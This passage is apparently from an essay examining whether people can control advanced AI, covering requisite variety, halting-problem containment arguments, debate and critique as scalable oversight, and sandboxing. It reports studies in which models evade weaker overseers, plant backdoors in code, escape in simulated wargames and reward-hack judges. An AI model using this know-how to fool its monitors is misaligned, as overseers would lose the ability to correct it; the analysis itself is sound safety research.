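If the regulator picks A for the odd-numbered disturbances and B for the even-numbered ones, the only outcomes are p, r, t and v. No strategy produces fewer than four different outcomes, because each letter appears once in each column and so can come up at most twice across the eight disturbances.

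The general law is

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses).

H measures variety in bits. When *n* possibilities are equally likely, H is log₂ *n*, so the eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the two responses have 1 bit. That leaves at least 2 bits of variety in the outcomes, the same as four equally likely outcomes. A regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes by at most the variety of its own responses.

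The formula gives the best case. An overseer who approves or refuses at random has a full bit of variety per decision but regulates nothing, because the decisions don't depend on the disturbances.

The law follows from how someone can fill in a table, so no invention will overturn it. But it assumes that the same response to two different disturbances never leads to the same outcome, and an off switch breaks this assumption. If stopping a system leads to the same safe state whatever has gone wrong, an overseer can deal with all eight disturbances with that one response. But the overseer also loses the system's work, so they will want to stop it only when necessary. They then need two responses, stopping the system and letting it run, and a way of telling when to use each.

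A milder exception is buffering, which reduces the effect of disturbances before the regulator acts, as insulation does for a heated house. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for it by subtracting another constant, K, from the right-hand side of the formula.

H also depends only on how often disturbances happen, not on how much harm they do. If one disturbance accounts for 93% of cases and seven others for 1% each, the total variety of all eight is only about 0.56 bits. The formula gives the seven rare disturbances little weight, although one of them may be the disaster the overseer is there to prevent.

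### Whether an overseer must be as complex as the machine

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states a stronger version of the law, that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control. If that were true without qualification, people could not control anything more complex than themselves. But this version comes from a later generalisation that treats variety as a synonym for complexity. Ashby warned against blaming a system's size when it is hard to regulate, because the usual cause is the variety of the disturbances.

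Only variety that affects the goal counts. If p, r, t and v are all acceptable outcomes, the regulator in the table has succeeded completely with two responses. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can bring him at most 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the total. He therefore can't counter every movement, but knowing where the main attack will come could be enough, and that takes very few bits.

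The disturbances may also vary less than they seem to. Three independent faults that can each be present or absent have eight combinations, or 3 bits of variety. If all three have the same cause and always occur together, there are only two combinations, or 1 bit. Ashby wrote that finding such a pattern may be the "only hope" for a regulator that can't add responses. Designers can also reduce the variety by limiting what a system may do.

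Finally, people can use other regulators. Ashby imagined 20 men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may be unable to adjust every room by hand, but they may succeed as mechanics who maintain air conditioners. The extra capacity comes from the machines, which sense the state of each room without passing the information through a person. Ashby then asked whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. He thought his law did not rule this out. Such a regulator is close to what worries proponents of the argument now.

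A proponent can reply that a mechanic needs only a thermometer to tell whether an air conditioner works, whereas nobody has an equally simple test for an AI system that oversees other AI systems. That is a serious difficulty, but it concerns how well people can check their helpers, which the law of requisite variety doesn't address.

### Applying the law to AI

Chin and colleagues treat requisite variety as one of four requirements for being in control. They distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. If an owner sets a heating system never to run at full power, its effective variety is less than its intrinsic variety, and only the effective variety helps on a very cold day.

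Claude Code's users can approve or refuse each request, so each decision can carry up to 1 bit. They approve 97% of requests, which lowers the average to about 0.19 bits per decision. That may be enough if dangerous requests are rare, but users who approve everything have no effective variety, even though they could still refuse.

Oversight also has to happen often enough. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar point about law, that a single audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents that keeps producing new behaviour. It describes this use of Ashby's law as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", which seems right. A proof would have to specify the disturbances that a fleet of agents can cause, how often each occurs, and which outcomes are acceptable.

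The law also poses a problem for people who want to restrict AI systems. Chin and colleagues point out that giving a company's drivers more discretion lets the company handle more surprises, but also gives the drivers more ways to work against its goals. Similarly, an agent with few permitted actions is easier to oversee but less able to handle surprises.

### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, and others run for ever. A program that counts from 1 to 100 finishes, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. Many programs are harder to classify. For example, a number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. A program that tries the odd numbers in turn and stops at the first perfect one finishes only if an odd perfect number exists, and mathematicians have been unable for centuries to determine whether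 one does.

Running a program gives an answer only if the program finishes. One still running after a year might finish tomorrow or never. The halting problem is to find a general checker, a program that takes any program and its input and always determines in finite time whether that program would finish.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such checker can exist. If someone had one, they could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of another program as input. Contrary uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the program would finish, and stops if it wouldn't.

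When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right can't exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem like this "undecidable".

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to argue that no program can reliably tell whether other programs will harm people. Their proof has five steps:

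1. Suppose there is a harm checker that can take any program and input and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. While T is running, it can't harm anyone. The new program therefore does harm only if T finishes, because only then does it reach the harmful part.
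4. Use the harm checker on the new program. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes on I, and if the answer is "harmless", it doesn't.
5. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the harm checker can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and take at least one harmful action. They define containing the machine as blocking it when it would do harm and letting it act when it would not. They conclude that no algorithm can do this in every case.

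This last step is weaker than the proof before it. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and eraser can in effect carry out any program, but it doesn't follow that this person will do something harmful afterwards. Likewise, a machine might be able to run every program without ever doing anything harmful afterwards. The theorem covers the class of all programs, but whether it covers a particular superintelligence depends on what that machine does as well as what it could do.

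*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, described containment as impossible in principle. The published version claims this only of "total containment", and adds that people may be able to make the checker's error rate as small as they like, though not zero. IMDEA Networks, one of the researchers' institutes, made a broader claim in its announcement, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the paper as showing that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible".

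### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can still predict what many individual programs will do. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about whether programs halt.

They also discuss "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping, for a given number of states. No general method can identify them, and the number of symbols grows very quickly as states are added. The record was 4,098 symbols for five states and more than 10^18,267 for six. The paper treated the five-state case as unsettled, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, though each further case may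 need new ideas.

The theorem also doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. The program in the proof could be a few lines long, and the same reasoning applies to ordinary software. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off events that end in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. If undecidability made oversight hopeless, it would be hopeless for phone apps too. In an article by Yuan (2021), Alfonseca compares human-level AI to people and asks whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances.

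The reply is that people trust phones because they have long experience with limited machines, and that experience might not justify the same confidence in a superintelligence that keeps learning. This is reasonable, but it depends on the machine's capability and adaptability, not on the theorem.

The most useful objection is that an overseer doesn't have to classify every program. Suppose a checker spends up to an hour looking for a proof that a program is safe, and the program runs only if the checker finds one. This checker always finishes, and if its definition of safety is right and its proofs are sound, it never approves a harmful program. Turing's result only means that it must refuse some harmless programs, however long its owners let it search. Those refusals lose useful work but don't hurt anyone directly. People already use Lean in roughly this way, accepting a theorem only if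 Lean can verify its proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, proving that software has the properties its designers want, works only for restricted kinds of programs and inputs. They mention train scheduling as a success. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need the state of the world as its input, and they think the restrictions would make it useless for such work. They may be right, but computability theory can't settle a prediction about which systems will be useful.

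Sceptics sometimes point out, correctly, that the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. In principle, a checker could follow such a machine until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This makes almost no practical difference, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

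### Systems that nobody built to be verified

A more immediate problem with running only verified systems is that developers don't build current AI systems to be verified. A language model consists of billions of numbers that developers adjust through training. No programmer wrote down what each number is for, so there is no design to check the model against. Programmers can prove that a sorting program works because they can define "sorted" precisely, but nobody can define "never harms people" with similar precision. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a perfectly reliable set of rules.

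The main obstacle here is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. A typical language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each token, so that calculation always finishes and anyone can see the result by running it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Testers can try only a tiny share of them, and nobody has a proof that covers the rest.

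The halting problem becomes more relevant when a model works as an agent, because the model can write programs, run them, and continue without a set limit. An owner can make every run end by limiting its time or steps, but this doesn't show whether the run will do harm before it ends.

This reply shows that people can't currently use today's models if they require proof that a whole model is safe. It doesn't rule out building more verifiable systems or checking an agent's work one piece at a time. For example, a company could require a proof that a program never sends data outside its network, without proving anything about the model that wrote the program.

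### Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy argues more broadly that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. The abstract offers arguments and supporting evidence from several fields, and notes that nobody has formally established that control is possible. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes control for granted, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible.

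One of his arguments resembles Turing's. In *On Controllability of AI*, he imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to an AI that is supposed to follow every order. Whether it obeys or disobeys, it fails to do what it was told. This shows that nothing can follow every possible order, including contradictory ones. A soldier couldn't obey that order either, but armies still function because officers have no reason to give it.

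Yampolskiy also appeals to requisite variety and to the good regulator theorem, a related result by Roger Conant and Ashby that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. He argues that if people can't model a mind far beyond their own, they can't regulate it. But Chin and colleagues interpret the theorem as requiring a model of only the features necessary for control. A thermostat's model of a room, for example, may be a single number. The theorem doesn't establish whether controlling a superintelligence would require modeling its intentions, which people might be unable to work out, or something much simpler, such as whether it can reach the internet.

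His most important claim is that anything less than complete safety is insufficient when human extinction is at stake. He accepts that people can make AI safer, but he considers the control problem unsolvable because they can't make it perfectly safe. This argument is somewhat persuasive. If agents made one serious error per billion actions, a million agents each taking a thousand actions a day would make about one such error daily. If a single error could kill everyone, nobody would be able to learn from it.

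However, most errors are not fatal to everyone, and an annual risk above zero doesn't have to add up to certain catastrophe. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year would add up to about a 63% chance within a century. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. These figures are illustrative, but the difference between them depends on how quickly people improve their safeguards, which no one can predict from an impossibility theorem.

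Yampolskiy's conclusion is therefore correct if "control" means a guarantee against every failure, but people don't have that kind of control over bridges, medicines or one another. If "control" means reliably achieving one's goals, people can keep it despite some failures. Whether they can keep it over advanced AI depends on how often the AI fails and how severe the failures are.

### What mathematics settles

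Mathematical proofs show that no checker can approve every harmless program and block every harmful one. Under Ashby's assumptions, they also show that a regulator with a fixed set of responses can't keep outcomes constant as disturbances grow more varied. These results count against any promise of a perfect remedy, but premise 3 requires a stronger claim, that the available remedies are not good enough.

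A company could help test that claim with a proof-or-refuse rule, which would let its agents act only when a checker had proved that the action met certain safety conditions. The company would then measure how much useful work the rule blocked. The theorem would matter little in practice if the rule blocked 2% of that work, but at 95% the company would probably abandon the rule, and overseers would again have to judge most actions without a proof. The share blocked would probably differ between a payroll system and a research agent, and would change as proofs became easier to write. The company would also need to measure the harm caused by actions that met the conditions.

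## Using AI systems to help people oversee AI systems

Even without a proof, a person may still be able to judge an AI system's work with help from another AI system. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work they could not judge alone, usually with this kind of help. It is the main reply to premise 3 because the helpers can improve along with the systems being judged. The helpers will probably be much better in ten years, even though people will still read at about the same speed.

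The best-known methods are critique, debate and decomposition, and each gives the person a different job. In critique, the person checks faults that a model claims to have found. In debate, the person decides between two models that argue against each other. In decomposition, the person checks pieces of work small enough to understand.

### Critique

In a critique, a second model reads a task and the finished work, such as a request for a program and the program itself, and lists the faults it claims to find. A person checks these claims, then accepts the work, rejects it or sends it back.

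Critique from an AI system helps people oversee AI work because checking a fault is usually easier than finding it. A programmer might need an hour to discover that a function fails when given an empty list. If a critic points out the problem, the programmer can test that one case in a minute. Critique helps less when the critic finds nothing, because the person can't tell whether the work is sound or the critic missed something.

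*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 which found that critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also reported faults that did not exist. The 2022 study found that larger models write better critiques, but also that their own work is harder to critique.

In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues used models in place of people. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems and defended its solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judges in those three accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. The critic made no clear difference in the other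 two.

The critic seemed to help only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings where the critic didn't help. In those pairings, the judge checked solutions much less often when it had a critique, and took the critic's opinion itself as evidence. This looks a lot like automation bias, so a person might well do the same. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument gave no measurable improvement over a single critique.

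### Debate

A critic can be wrong in ways that the person doesn't notice. Another model could criticise the critique, and another could criticise that. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed turning this series into a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
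5. Developers train both systems to win.

The debate produces a verdict, which developers use for training. Once training is over, the system can answer questions without a debate.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The systems follow one line of argument until they reach a point that the person can settle, rather than listing everything in favour of each place. A system that changes its answer along the way loses.

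The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and systems trained to win will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues think the claim has to be tested in each setting.

Counting primes shows how a debate could settle a question far too big for the judge. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one system claims there are 80,000. It then has to say how many are in each half of the range. If the two numbers add up to 80,000, at least one of them is false, and the other system picks that half. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do 20 additions and test whether that number is prime. If the first system had given the true count, its opponent would have had no false half to pick.

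In complexity theory, a judge who can do a modest amount of calculation can check any answer that comes with a short proof. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge can settle many more questions if two perfect players debate them. These are the problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with modest memory and unlimited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount of the debate the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds very little reading.

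These proofs treat the judge as a reliable algorithm, but people make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A person who got 2% of additions wrong would have about a one-in-three chance of making at least one mistake in the 20 rounds above.

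Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each image. With pixels chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then chose the true digit 88.9% of the time, but it was choosing between two digits instead of ten. In a version where the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the judge was right 74.4% of the time, which is the fairer comparison.

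Neither player could lie about a pixel, but a debater in an ordinary argument can assert things the judge can't check. Irving and colleagues also worried that a dispute about advanced mathematics might come down to a step that uses concepts the judge doesn't know, and that people might believe whichever side agrees with what they already think.

### Experiments with human and model judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model that had read the story argued for different answers. The judge had not read it, but could see quotations that a tool had checked against the text. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The table shows how often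 judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the single consultant more persuasive. The proposal predicts this result, since a persuasive liar in a debate faces an equally persuasive opponent.

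These judges, however, could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story, so they lacked information rather than ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On the other tasks, it gave weaker judges little or no advantage.

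Newer results with people are positive but more modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological developments. They had about half the participants start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

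The debates clearly helped people to correct themselves, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges did much better, probably because the researchers had selected and trained them and given them verified quotations. Participants in the newer study read one debate, with three short statements from each side. Their more confident judgements were somewhat more accurate. Those made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but made up only about 28% of the total. When Carro and colleagues combined people's independent votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%.

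The way a side argues also affects the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which techniques such as jargon and fallacies moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, right or wrong.

All these experiments tested debate as an aid to a judge, but Irving and colleagues proposed it mainly as a way to train systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Debate raised the model's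 peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% it reached when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

This is good evidence that adversarial checking can protect a weak judge during training, at least on problems with known answers. But it worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, even when the solution was right. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on persuasion, limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies also removed its advantage over coached debaters. However, a 150-word limit excludes sound objections that take longer to explain.

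### Breaking a task into parts

Decomposition starts with a task that is too big for anyone to judge as a whole. A person or a model divides it into smaller questions, and divides those again if necessary. People or models answer the small questions, and someone combines the answers. People can then check each part of the combined answer.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions of this approach. In "factored cognition", a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. In "iterated distillation and amplification", developers train a model to imitate a person's judgement, then give the person copies of that model as assistants. They then train a new model to imitate the assisted person, and repeat the process.

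Developers can also train a model to score every step of another model's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and code, where steps can often be judged right or wrong. Much of what agents do can't be judged that way, and the paper says it is too early to rank the method against debate for agents in real use.

Decomposition lets people check a large plan in small parts, but it can miss conflicts between those parts. Someone could divide the plan to reorganise a hospital into 300 questions, such as whether a ward has enough beds or whether the nurses' shifts are legal, and a person could check each answer. But if two departments both planned to use the same operating theatre on Tuesdays, each department's plan would pass, and people would find the clash only if someone thought to ask about it.

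Work can also go wrong as a whole even though every step is right. For example, a solution to a science problem can narrow down a number by trial and error without making a mistake, and so avoid the analysis that the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions that reach the right answer by shortcuts like this. It tried a tool that looks for errors in individual steps, but only about 42% of the solutions the tool flagged had really used a shortcut.

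Decomposition doesn't reduce the total amount of work, and the person in the hospital example still has 300 answers to check. They could save time by checking only the answers on which models disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two models work together to trace a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. The judge then has far less to read, but will never check a mistake that both models make.

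The volume of AI output has received less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, no published work addresses how to extend human oversight to large volumes of output. The paper also finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies do use simpler automated checks, such as the one in Claude Code.

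### Oversight scored like chess

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far oversight can stretch. They treat it as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rate both with the Elo system used in chess. If the system's rating is higher than the overseer's by a certain gap, the overseer's chance of winning is

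1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)).

With no gap, the chance is 50%. It falls to about 24% at a gap of 200, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an evader, and both can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their theory, a model must reach a minimum level of general ability before it improves at a game. Its rating in the game then rises steadily with general ability until it can't play any better, which happens quickly in noughts and crosses.

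They had models play four games and estimated the overseer's chance of success when the evader was 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
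| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Two of these figures are close to the 9% from the formula, but only by coincidence. The formula uses ratings in the game itself, while the table uses a gap in general ability and assumes oversight takes the best number of steps. Debate's 51.7% also looks better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

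The effect of ability on performance is more encouraging. In debate and the wargames, more capable models were better at overseeing but barely better at evading oversight. In backdoor code, evaders gained more from ability than overseers did, but this was because more capable evaders more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

These percentages don't predict how well people could oversee a real system. The researchers told the models to misbehave, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. The overseers were also models, and they lacked the tools and time that a serious organisation could give them.

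Engels and colleagues then consider oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. The gap in capability at each step is smaller than if the first model oversaw the strongest one directly, but every step has to succeed.

For example, suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game. Suppose also that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an evader of equal general ability. The table shows the chances.

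| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work much better than one, but beyond four, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game doesn't favour overseers, a single step is best, and its chance of success is only about 1%. Extra steps therefore help most when overseeing is already easier than evading. Developers can sometimes arrange this, for instance by requiring systems to write simple code.

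### Who checks the checker

If people need one AI system to check another's work, they seem to need a third to check the checker, and so on without end. A proponent of the argument can say that people must either trust some system they haven't checked or check it themselves, which, according to premise 2, they can't do.

The series can end, however, if each check is easier than the one before. In the debate about primes, a person who couldn't check the original count can still check the last number. A critic that reports a failing input gives the programmer something to run, so the programmer doesn't have to trust the critic. This reply works for questions that can be reduced to something a person or a mechanical test can settle, but a dispute about how hospital staff will react to a plan may end with two predictions and no way to choose between them.

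People can also test a checker on work whose faults they know, as Reid and colleagues recommend for human reviewers. If a checker catches 95 of 100 planted faults, people have good reason to rely on it to catch similar ones. But it might miss kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* found that model judges miss shortcuts in problems beyond their own ability, and those are the problems people most need help with.

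Several checkers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Three checkers that each miss 10% of faults will all miss only 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same faults. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

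Discussing a case seems to help models more when the models are different. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Members of those panels tended to switch to the majority's answer, and those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. But even different models may make the same mistakes if developers train them on similar data.

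One good checker can be enough for a panel of overseers to succeed, but in Engels and colleagues' model, a chain of overseers fails if any step fails. If the failures are independent, the chain is less likely to succeed than any single step, so four steps that each have a 76% chance of success have only a 33% chance of all succeeding. An undetected failure early in the chain would be especially serious because the misaligned model would become the overseer at the next step. People can reduce this risk by testing each model directly as well as relying on the previous one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that make errors either accumulate or shrink.

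Using more AI systems doesn't always increase supervision. Anthropic found that teams of agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. An AI system that checks another is also limited by the evidence it gets, such as the other system's written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

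### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems can also help by finding ways to make other systems behave better, which would leave overseers with fewer problems to catch. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) applied this idea to scalable oversight. AI agents proposed ideas and ran experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reported that they did better than human researchers.

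*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study that gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them and measured the results on public tests. They reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

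Anthropic reports that, on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model had scored 60 out of 100, the automated researchers would have raised its score to 94 and the human researchers to 68.

The automated researchers repeatedly tested and revised their methods, so part of their lead over people may come from making more attempts rather than having better ideas. They would still be useful in that case, since developers can run many more attempts with machines than with people.

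This result counts against premise 3 for failures that people can already measure. The automated researchers needed little supervision because the tests showed whether they had succeeded. A method could still improve the score without improving the behaviour, much as the programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed simple tests but failed the full set. Tests that the agents had not used are a sensible protection against this, but they too cover only failures that somebody has already described.

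Developers don't always know which failures to look for. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment. The company has since added tests for those behaviours, including a badly configured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Automated researchers can now work on that failure too, but people learned to measure it only after the incidents.

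## Restricting what systems may do instead of checking each action

Proofs, critics and debates all help someone judge what a system has done. People can also limit what a system can do, so that less of its behaviour needs judging. Some opponents of the argument from human limits therefore think it wrongly assumes that oversight means inspecting every step. If they are right, premise 3 is false, because restrictions can protect people from actions that nobody inspects.

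### Lee's case from ordinary management

In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues for restricting what AI agents may do instead of checking each action. Claude Code kept asking him to approve commands that he often didn't understand, and he got tired of this and gave blanket permission for many common ones. He quotes a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warned that organisations might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to competitors. Lee calls this warning a failure of imagination, because approving each step is only one way to supervise someone.

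Lee argues that people delegate work all the time, and there is always a risk that the person they hire will pursue other goals at their expense. Employers' methods for managing this risk are neither free nor perfect, but they work well enough that most people are comfortable hiring. He thinks many of these methods will work with AI agents too.

One way to restrict a system is to apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a worker access only to what the job requires. Claude Code could reach only the files in the folder where Lee had set it to work, so he could let it edit them without much risk. Other coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, run in a sandbox, a separate virtual computer meant to keep them from affecting anything outside it. The user waits for the result and, if it's bad, deletes that copy of the agent and starts again.

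Lee thinks such restrictions work better with AI than with people. An employee does many different tasks in a week, and strict limits on access would slow them down. But a company can create a new copy of an agent for each task and give it exactly the files it needs, usually without real customer data.

A careful company also puts an agent's code through the checks it already uses for human programmers. It runs automated tests, has an experienced developer read the code, and releases it to staff or 1% of users before everyone else. It also records every change so it can quickly undo a bad one. A video game start-up might skip formal review, while a hospital system might test an update for months. Lee sees similar habits outside software, such as reviewing detailed plans before building a factory.

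He accepts that agents may do harm, and he expects some organisations to supervise them badly and learn by trial and error. But he sees no reason to think that delegating work leads to an AI takeover.

The sandbox is probably the best part of Lee's case. It reduces *p*, the share of actions that nobody can undo, without slowing the agent down. An agent that deletes 10,000 files in a sandbox has done no lasting damage, even if nobody was watching.

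But finished work has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and then human limits matter again. Someone has to review the code, and reviewers may already have more than they can check. Automated tests help only if they test the right things, and one reader of Understanding AI commented that AI-written tests often didn't.

Gradual release needs less human attention but, like checking a sample, tends to miss rare faults. Suppose a service with a million users tries a change on 1% of them, or 10,000 people. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 will show up for about ten of them, and somebody will probably complain. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing up in the trial.

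### Between full autonomy and constant supervision

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is aligning the model and leaving safety decisions to it, and the other is having a person approve everything it does. Much like proponents of the argument, they reject constant approval as a general solution because it removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins.

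They list many forms of control between these extremes. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. Engineers can build in fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. They can also duplicate critical parts, restrict access, and make actions reversible. AI safety researchers have added other methods, such as training systems to refer uncertain or risky decisions to a person.

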